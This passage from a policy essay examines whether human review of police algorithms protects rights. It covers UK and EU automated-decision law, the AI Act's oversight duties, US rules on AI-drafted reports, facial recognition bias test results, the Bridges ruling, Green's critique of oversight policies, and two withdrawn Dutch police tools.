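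### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers law enforcement, similarly barred UK police from taking significant decisions by solely automated means unless the law required or authorised them, according to the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025.

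The 2025 Act makes it harder to avoid the rules by adding a token reviewer. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

Suppose a police force uses a reoffending score to choose who can join a programme that keeps them out of court. An officer who reads each file and can overrule the score is meaningfully involved in the decision, while one who confirms 60 scores in ten minutes hardly is. The case is less clear if an officer reads the files but rarely departs from the score because supervisors question every override. The ICO's advice to give reviewers enough time, training and authority is probably a fair guide to such cases, but the Act doesn't set a minimum reading time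 or an expected override rate.

The test also doesn't measure whether the person improves the decision. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied were plainly involved in their decisions, yet their overrides raised misconduct by about 15%.

In other ways the Act gives police more freedom to automate. They can take many significant decisions without human involvement, as long as they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A force can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, the force still needs the affected person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the automated decision.

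### Tools that only sort

Most police models sort or rank material and leave the decision to a person, so the rules on automated decisions often don't apply to them. For example, an investigator reads each of the 5,850 reports that the imagined sextortion model flags and decides whether to call the victim, so the software doesn't make that decision alone.

The 100 genuine reports that the model did not flag are a harder case. A victim could argue that not flagging her report was a decision that significantly affected her. The force could reply that it was not a decision, because her report stayed in the system and any officer could have opened it. This reply is convincing if staff handle unflagged reports in the ordinary way, as the Dutch police do with every fraud report from a victim. It is much weaker if nobody opens a report without a flag. The Law Enforcement Directive doesn't define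 "decision", so its wording allows both arguments.

A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, supports a broad reading of the word "decision". The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a police risk score that officers nearly always follow could be an automated decision even though an officer signs the form. But the ruling did not interpret the police directive, and it concerned someone with a bad score rather than someone the software overlooked.

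### Individual review of airline passengers

Courts have described the human reviewer's work in more detail for airline security. Under EU law, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria the unit set in advance. Staff review each match individually before passing it to the police or another authority. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld this system but restricted how countries may use it.

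The underlying law requires "pre-determined" criteria. The court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It also objected to the opacity of AI, because if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the individual review may become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the match effectively in court.

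Lawyers disagree about how much machine learning the court's ruling allows. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law, calls the passage ambiguous and suggests that countries could use machine learning to set the criteria under very strict conditions. The court's objection to self-learning doesn't cover a model that developers train, test and then lock, as the College of Policing advises, because such a model can't change its own criteria. The objection to opacity might still apply, because locking a model doesn't make it easier to understand.

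Opacity is a bigger problem for passenger data than for crime reports, because an investigator can usually check a crime report by reading it. A booking contains a name, a route and a means of payment, and seldom shows whether the passenger is a trafficker, so the reviewer depends much more on knowing what produced the match.

The court also set conditions for the review. Countries must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the passenger unit must have objective criteria for judging a match. Reviewers must consider whether the passenger may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the automated process was discriminatory. If they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion, they must not pass the match on. Authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's result.

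People affected by a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. They don't necessarily get to see the criteria at that stage, but a judge who reviews the decision must be able to examine them.

Another Verfassungsblog (2023) article points to the court's view that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. On this reasoning, poor review weakens the justification for screening passengers at all. The court did not set a maximum error rate for reviewers, and its ruling applies only to passenger data, although a lawyer challenging another police model could use its arguments about fundamental rights.

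### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use, so it can cover a tool even if a person makes every decision. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include facial recognition used to identify people at a distance and several kinds of police tool, such as those that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rules on human oversight. The provider, which develops or supplies the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

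- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A police force that develops its own model can be both provider and deployer.

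These duties concern what overseers can do. A facial recognition system with clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working "reject" button could largely meet them, even if its operators never reject a match.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer can't act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the system's operator to be one of the two. Article 14(5) doesn't explicitly require the second person to work without knowing the first person's conclusion, though "separately" may imply it. A force would be wise to read it that way, because volunteers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues shifted their judgements towards an earlier one. Both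 people could also verify the identification from the face alone, without any other evidence.

The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is narrower than a general exemption for the police, because a law has to provide for the exception. But Article 14 contains no test of what is disproportionate, so the same match could need two reviewers in one country and only one in another.

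Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems from the high-risk duties if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a preparatory task. A program that sorts sentences by topic for an analyst might qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as one that scores a named man's risk of violence. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, exempt systems must still appear in an EU database, although providers now have to supply less information about them.

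The high-risk duties don't bind police forces yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes policing, is 2 December 2027.

Systems already in use may have longer to comply. If one unit of a system was lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off date, the provider can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. As adopted in 2024, the Act required systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed. A police force could therefore buy a facial recognition system in 2027 and use it for some time before Article 14 applied to it.

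### American rules on AI-drafted reports

The US has no consistent national framework for police AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026). The article names California and Utah as states that recently passed laws on police reports written with generative AI. Both laws apply based on how an officer wrote the report, whether or not it leads to an arrest.

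Utah and California both require the report to disclose the use of AI, and both make the officer the reviewer. Utah requires the author to certify that they have checked the text for accuracy. In California, the officer's signature verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Neither law requires a second reader, so each depends on the officer noticing what the software got wrong or left out.

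### Records of the review

The rules differ most in the evidence of review they require. The table lists the record each rule requires and whether anyone has to show that the review works.

| Rule | Record of the review | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule on automated police decisions | No specific record of the reviewer's reasoning | The force must be able to show that it follows the directive, but not how often reviewers make mistakes |
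| UK test of meaningful involvement | No set form, though a force would need evidence if someone disputed the decision | The test concerns the person's involvement, not their accuracy |
| EU passenger-data ruling | Documentation of the automated processing and the individual review | Regulators and courts must be able to check that the process is lawful |
| EU two-person check | Automatic log entries for each verification may be enough | Reviewers need the right competence and training, but Article 14 sets no accuracy test for them |
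| Utah law on AI-drafted reports | A disclosure and the officer's certification | None |
| California law on AI-drafted reports | A disclosure, the officer's signature, the first draft, and a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on | None |

The record required by California law is the most useful for studying review because it includes the first draft, which Axon's Draft One originally didn't save. But the law doesn't require anyone to compare the draft with the signed report.

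Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive also requires EU police to keep general logs that show when and why someone consulted personal data and, as far as possible, who it was. The directive allows police to use these logs for self-monitoring, so a supervisor could check them for rushed reviews without creating a new record. For example, if an investigator opened 40 flagged reports in two minutes, the supervisor could tell that they could not have read them all. The logs would not show what the investigator concluded or whether the conclusions were right.

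### Duties about data and monitoring

Other duties apply whether or not a person reviews each output. The European Union requires police to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Police must also distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. A victim's date of birth is a fact, while an investigator's view that her report concerns sextortion is an assessment. A model's flag isn't anyone's personal assessment, but it is closer to the investigator's view than to the date of birth, so a force should avoid recording it as an established fact.

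Before sending personal data to another authority, police must check its quality as far as practicable. They should also include the information the recipient needs to judge how reliable the data is. For a facial recognition candidate, this would presumably include the fact that nobody has yet corroborated the match.

These rules protect the accuracy of information about individuals, not the quality of a model. A classifier could miss half of all sextortion reports without making any stored record inaccurate. The directive deals with such risks mainly through impact assessments. Before using technology that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, a force must describe the risks and its measures against them. In some high-risk cases it must also consult the data protection regulator. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the rules, it has up to six weeks to give written advice,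 or about ten if it extends the period.

The AI Act will place more direct duties on providers of high-risk systems. Their training, validation and test data must meet quality criteria, and their technical documentation must show that their systems comply with the Act. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, following a written plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. A good plan for the sextortion model would include regular samples of unflagged reports.

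To check for bias, someone may need to know the ethnicity or health of the people in the data. Under the 2026 amendment, the European Union allows providers and deployers to use such information for this purpose if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They have to restrict access to the information and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A force that only uses a high-risk system may use the information to check, for example, whether its model misses more victims from one ethnic group, but the amendment doesn't require it to do so.

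The same amendment weakened a duty to train staff. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among people who use AI on their behalf. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This may spare small companies some paperwork, but it suits police reviewers poorly. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, specialists say that oversight relies on people with enough AI literacy, training and authority to notice when something is wrong. Article 14(5) will still require the two people who confirm a biometric identification to have the necessary competence and training.

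### British commitments and the planned law

All chief constables in the UK have signed the voluntary Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The department considers that the covenant adopts many relevant features of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to explain how a tool works, what data it uses and how people oversee it.

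The standard is not mandatory for police. By September 2024, the department had received only two police records, one on DARAT, a tool used by Hampshire and Thames Valley, and one on West Midlands Police's exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. Forces were certainly using more than two algorithms, so readers could learn little from the published records about police AI as a whole.

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have made these records a legal duty. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Baroness Doocey pointed out that the College of Policing now expects forces to complete them, but a force that refused would break no law. Lord Katz, for the government, objected that the standard was designed for government departments and was too technical to inform the public. He also warned that disclosing every tool could compromise police tactics,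 and said the government was working on other transparency measures. The risk to tactics is a real objection, though exemptions could reduce it. The technical language is a reason to write a better form.

Lord Katz also told the Lords that forces using an inherently opaque system must compensate with controls such as rigorous testing, performance monitoring and "strong human review", or not use it. The research on reviewers would support something close to this. But he did not define strong review, and a minister's assurance in a debate is not a statutory standard. When another peer asked how well officers were trained in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Lord Katz said he would have to write with the details. For most operational policing, though, officers would instead need to know the separate rules in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act.

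The UK government plans a specific law on police facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* (2026) reports that an independent body could pause deployments and would consult on a new code of practice. Police would have to show evidence from independent tests that the technology doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race.

Such tests would be a firmer duty than anything in the covenant, but they would measure the algorithm, not the people who check its matches. Participants in the government's public dialogue asked for regular audits and specialised training in handling misidentifications. The code of practice could require both, along with a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's conclusion and a written note of the independent evidence before any arrest.

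## Can human review protect people's rights?

Governments often defend police tools by pointing to the people who check them. After the Dutch police dropped RTI-G, a tool that predicted who would become violent, the justice minister told parliament that staff had always interpreted its output (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66)*, 2023). A Home Office spokesperson similarly defended a biased facial recognition algorithm, telling Wilding and Boffey that "there is human involvement in every step of the process" (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). How good this defence is depends on which right is at stake.

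### What a reviewer adds

A person can consider facts that a model never receives. According to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023), RTI-G used sex, age and criminal record. It could therefore treat two 30-year-old men with the same record identically. A neighbourhood officer may know that one of them has stopped drinking and found work, and that the other threatened his neighbour last week.

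Review can also prevent harm, whereas a complaint or lawsuit usually comes after it. An officer may notice that the man in a video has a tattoo that the facial recognition candidate lacks, and rule the candidate out before police contact him. The officer can write that reason down, which gives a supervisor or judge much more to examine and dispute than a similarity score of 0.83 would.

The people who make decisions can also answer for them. In *Police use of AI*, written for the civil liberties group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) argues that a human must make decisions and be liable for them, because an AI system can't be held accountable for its errors. One of her examples is West Midlands Police's 2025 decision to ban fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The force relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot that officers had not properly checked. An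 inquiry can ask officers why they didn't check it properly, and the force can discipline them.

Green (2022), a leading critic of human oversight, accepts part of this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He agrees that officials need discretion because fixed rules can't anticipate every situation, and that people tend to find algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones. But he doubts that reviewers do what lawmakers expect of them.

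### Liberty

Review protects liberty best when reviewers finish before the police approach anyone. An investigator who has a match from a recorded image can spend days checking where the matched person was at the time of the crime. With live facial recognition, officers may have only seconds before the person walks away, so they often stop the person to complete the check.

Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him. They didn't arrest him, so the human check eventually worked, but it didn't prevent the detention, and Thompson had to prove his identity.

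The wrongful arrests in Detroit and elsewhere show that slower reviews can fail too. According to police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from facial recognition searches of the Police National Database as of November 2025. This is weak evidence that review works, because forces don't always log their searches, and nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

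A prediction can also restrict someone's freedom through many small decisions. NL Times reports that the police gave people flagged by RTI-G the label "security risk person", screened them more often and required them to cooperate. An officer who approves one extra check may reasonably consider it minor, and nobody may notice that the same person has been checked a dozen times unless someone reviews all the checks together.

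### Privacy

Much of the harm to privacy happens before a reviewer sees anything. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, cites a consultancy's count of 13.3 million faces scanned by live facial recognition in England and Wales since 2015. The police used it 613 times in that period, an average of about 21,700 faces per use. Officers look only at the few faces that the software matches to a watchlist. Rejecting every false match would not reduce the number of people scanned.

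Similarly, HMICFRS found that some custody photos remained searchable after police should have deleted them. An operator comparing two faces would usually have no way to know that one of the photos should have been deleted. The review could therefore work as intended, with the operator correctly identifying a man, even though police should no longer have had his photo to search.

In Bristol, the council and Avon and Somerset Police put data on more than 90% of residents into a database used to build predictive models, according to Cardoso. The data included mental health records, housing status and free school meals, and the models gave risk scores to adults and children. Residents were never told, and two of the models ran for years before their scores turned out to be inaccurate. A reviewer who ignored one of those scores would have protected a family from the score's effects, but the family's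 records would have stayed in the database.

Review can add to the intrusion, because the reviewer has to open someone's file. In the sextortion example, investigators read 4,950 reports that have nothing to do with the crime, though this is less intrusive than reading all 100,000. HMICFRS similarly says that retrospective facial recognition reduces the need to circulate people's pictures in media appeals. A force therefore has to compare the tool with what it would otherwise do, and an investigator reviewing a single file cannot make that comparison.

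Limits on what police collect and how long they keep it protect privacy more directly than human review does. The ICO found in its first five audits that forces generally had a documented lawful basis for facial recognition and took care not to use more data than necessary in live deployments. Those safeguards cover everyone who walks past the cameras, including people whose images no officer reviews.

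### Equal treatment

Reviewers can prevent most of the harm from a biased model without making the model less biased. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of uninvolved people in group A and 6% in group B, and reviewers reject 80% of the false flags in both groups. After review, 0.4% of uninvolved people in group A and 1.2% in group B are still wrongly flagged, so the rate in group B remains three times as high.

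| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved people | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People the model wrongly flags | 200 | 600 |
| False flags that reviewers reject | 160 | 480 |
| People still wrongly flagged | 40 | 120 |

Harm falls by four fifths. Reviewers spare 640 people, three quarters of them in group B, and the gap between the groups narrows from 400 people to 80. These are substantial benefits. But an uninvolved person in group B is still three times as likely as one in group A to face a wrongful investigation, because the share of false flags that survive review cancels out:

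(10,000 × 0.06 × 0.2) / (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2) = 3

Better reviewers would leave fewer false flags, but the ratio between the groups would stay at three to one if they were equally accurate for both. If they rejected 95% of the false flags in each group, 10 people in group A and 30 in group B would remain. To bring group B down to 40, the same number as group A in the table, they would have to reject about 93% of its false flags while still rejecting 80% of group A's. A reviewer who sees one case at a time would not know to do this. Reviewers may also be worse at spotting mistakes about group B. If they rejected only 70% of group B's false flags and still rejected 80% of group A's, 180 people in group B would remain, and the ratio would rise to 4.5 to one.

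### What the laboratory found

The algorithm used to search the UK's Police National Database has much larger differences between groups at some settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests with photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory searched for them in a set of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photos, that was balanced by sex and ethnic group.

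In 3,914 of the searches, the database contained no picture of the volunteer, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table shows how often these false positives occurred, and how often the algorithm found the right person when the database did contain their picture.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
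|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people. Press reports focused mostly on the rate for Black women, which was almost 100 times the rate for White women. The rate was clearly higher for Black women, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Judging by the mix of volunteers, the laboratory ran about 800 of these searches for White women, so their rate of 0.1% represents roughly one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio.

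Ratios can also be misleading when the threshold changes. At 0.70, Black women's rate was only about five times White women's, but the gap between them had grown from 10 to 57 percentage points.

A false positive puts the person in the database at risk, because they may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search image. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searches had the same ethnic and gender mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of these candidates, although they make up about 1% of the arrests it used. White men would be 29% of the candidates, compared with 69% of the arrests.

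According to the National Physical Laboratory, the choice of whom to search for can matter even more than the algorithm. If police run more searches for young Black men, more innocent young Black men will appear as candidates, even if the algorithm treats every group alike. An operator comparing one pair of faces can't see this either.

### Relying on reviewers to absorb the bias

The laboratory tested only the algorithm and left the effect of operators' checks outside the study's scope. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the police are confident that training and established practice protect the public from the bias. It gives no figures for how often operators reject false candidates from each group, and none seem to be public.

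Police chiefs briefly imposed a higher threshold in 2024, and forces complained about it. Wilding and Boffey report that the change cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. The police acknowledged in their own documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

That drop is far larger than the laboratory results would suggest, where raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only about seven percentage points. One likely reason is that stills from shop cameras are often worse than the volunteers' good photos, and a poor image can lower the score of a correct match. Some of the lost matches must also have been false, but the published figures don't show how many.

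Victims suffer when police fail to identify the people who attacked them, so there is a case for the lower threshold. But the forces' argument depends on reviewers catching the extra false candidates. A force could test this by planting known errors and comparing how many the reviewers catch for each group.

Changing the model reduces the disparity without relying on each operator. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that, according to independent tests, can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Until it replaces the old one, people in the groups with more false positives depend more on the operator being careful.

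Outside overseers were slow to learn of the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said the regulator had heard about it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

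### Why a human check didn't satisfy the court

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal had already considered whether a human check is enough. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition. The public sector equality duty requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

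A court ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court accepted that this was a safeguard but held that the force still had a duty to inform itself by investigating the software, whether or not officers would catch its mistakes. The judges added that people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

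Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. This matters because someone stopped in the street cannot measure false positive rates, while the force can commission a test. The group calculation also supports the court's position, because officers could check every match conscientiously for years and never discover that one group has three times as many false flags as another.

The duty calls for investigations like the laboratory's tests of the national database, but police had been running face searches on it for about ten years when the Home Office commissioned those tests. *Bridges* doesn't settle what a force must do after it finds a disparity. The duty of due regard requires a force to consider the problem properly, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

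### Challenging a decision

To challenge a decision, people need to know that it was made and why, and they need a hearing from someone with the power to change it. RTI-G shows how human review can exist without providing any of these.

A Dutch member of parliament asked how people could defend themselves against the tool's risk profile. The minister replied that they could not always do so, because police would then have to tell suspects about ongoing investigations. She compared the tool to an identity check or a street camera. People could contest an algorithm if their case reached court, and police told those chosen for a "person-focused approach" when it began.

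Secrecy during an investigation is often justified. But a man whom police repeatedly screen and never charge may not get a court hearing. Even if police tell him that he is in a special programme, they may not tell him that a score helped to put him there, or which facts produced the score.

The member also asked how many people had received a score recently and what followed. The police had no data. Staff could consult the tool's reports, but the police didn't record the reports in their systems. So nobody can verify the minister's assurance that staff always interpreted the results, or count how often staff disagreed with them. A police spokeswoman had said it was unclear whether officers were still using the tool.

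Human review helps people challenge a police decision only if it leaves a record. If an officer wrote a short note saying that they had seen a man's high score, looked at his history over the last five years and decided against a visit, a court or complaints body could reconstruct the decision later. The UK's unlogged facial recognition searches are difficult to challenge because they leave no such record.

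Some laws give people a right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use the right. A force could reduce the burden by telling people about the decision as soon as secrecy is no longer necessary. It should also give the case to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision, since reviewers have a reason to defend their own judgement.

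### Green's argument about false security

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by making flawed tools seem safe.

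One of Green's main examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence. If the score can change a sentence, he argues, the court needed to ask whether the tool was good enough to influence how long someone spends in prison.

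He also thinks oversight policies shift blame downwards. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the technology, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

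The chief had a point about the investigation, because the line-up was flawed. Officers who ignore obvious warnings should answer for it. Green doesn't want to exempt them entirely, but he objects to blaming the person who made the last mistake for everyone else's. Someone who has to check 60 matches in an hour has little control over the algorithm's quality or the workload.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would put the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts a tool. The agency would first have to show that the tool's purpose is acceptable, since he thinks some uses, including police facial recognition, should be banned. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people should decide without it.

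If people and software would work together, the agency would have to test them together. It would first test members of the public in a laboratory, then study the officials who would use the tool, and keep monitoring those officials after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written case. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology.

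### How strong is the argument?

Like the override studies, Green's evidence applies better to tools that predict behaviour than to tools that sort reports. Even for predictions, he acknowledges the success of Allegheny County's child welfare staff as an exception.

Green also goes too far when he says that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm it wouldn't trust without many overrides. The number of overrides matters less than whether reviewers can tell which outputs to override. Most of the imagined sextortion model's flags are wrong, and no sensible force would act on them without review, but investigators can still use the model to find 810 victims. Green's own framework allows an untrustworthy algorithm to assist people when rigorous research shows a benefit.

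Green concedes that better design, such as having people record their own judgement first, might improve review. But he argues that even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a tool that is unjust when it works, such as one that expands surveillance, and that their involvement would make the tool harder to oppose. This is a serious argument against some tools, but it won't persuade someone who accepts the tool's purpose, and it isn't a reason to leave reviewers badly trained while the tool is in use.

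Institutional oversight can also become a formality. Avon and Somerset Police said that an ethics group reviewed its AI systems. Cardoso reports that when someone requested the group's records in 2023, it had held no meetings because the force had identified no model with potential ethical issues. In the national database case, the government commissioned a rigorous test, but the forces still got the fairer threshold reversed.

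Public approval is also a weaker safeguard when the harm falls mainly on a minority. Research published by the ICO found that people support police use of facial recognition if it is accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy. A council could approve a tool because it will never wrongly flag most residents, even though it will often wrongly flag a small group. Equality law, which doesn't depend on majority support, would still have to protect that group.

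Rejecting a tool doesn't remove bias from the decision either. Officers would go back to searching for suspects and judging risks in other ways, some of which may be less fair. Green's proposal would at least require an agency to compare the tool with those methods before launching it. A rule that only requires an officer to approve each output doesn't require that comparison.

### Two Dutch tools withdrawn

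The Dutch police stopped using RTI-G because they couldn't adequately show that it was useful, necessary or of sufficient quality. They had planned to re-examine its validity, but doubted its usefulness so much that they withdrew it instead. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* reports that Professor Schuilenburg criticised the police for never evaluating its effectiveness.

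The tool used ethnicity as a factor until 2017. People with Moroccan, Antillean or Somali backgrounds received higher scores, and the minister said she couldn't rule out that this had violated the constitutional ban on discrimination. She maintained that staff interpreted every score. If so, the higher scores continued despite this review until ethnicity was removed from the formula. Other factors, such as a criminal record, can still reflect unequal policing. Nobody studied whether the tool confirmed officers' existing suspicions.

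The police also used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which forecast where and when crime was likely. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system divided an area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted known suspects living nearby and recent incidents of a particular crime over 12 weeks, then estimated the chance of another incident. Staff combined the map of these estimates with other information, such as what neighbourhood officers knew, and recommended where to send patrols.

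This review could correct some mistakes. Staff might know that a string of burglaries had ended with an arrest, or that residents of a certain street rarely call the police. But CAS made no decision about a named person, so someone stopped more often because of a patrol would have struggled to trace the stops to the map. Using anonymous data protected privacy but did nothing to spread police attention fairly between neighbourhoods.

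The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, after ten years, following one of their regular evaluations. The Algorithm Register contains no further explanation. The police may have found CAS inaccurate, unfair or not worth the effort. Residents of the squares that CAS marked can't tell which, and neither can another force considering a similar tool.
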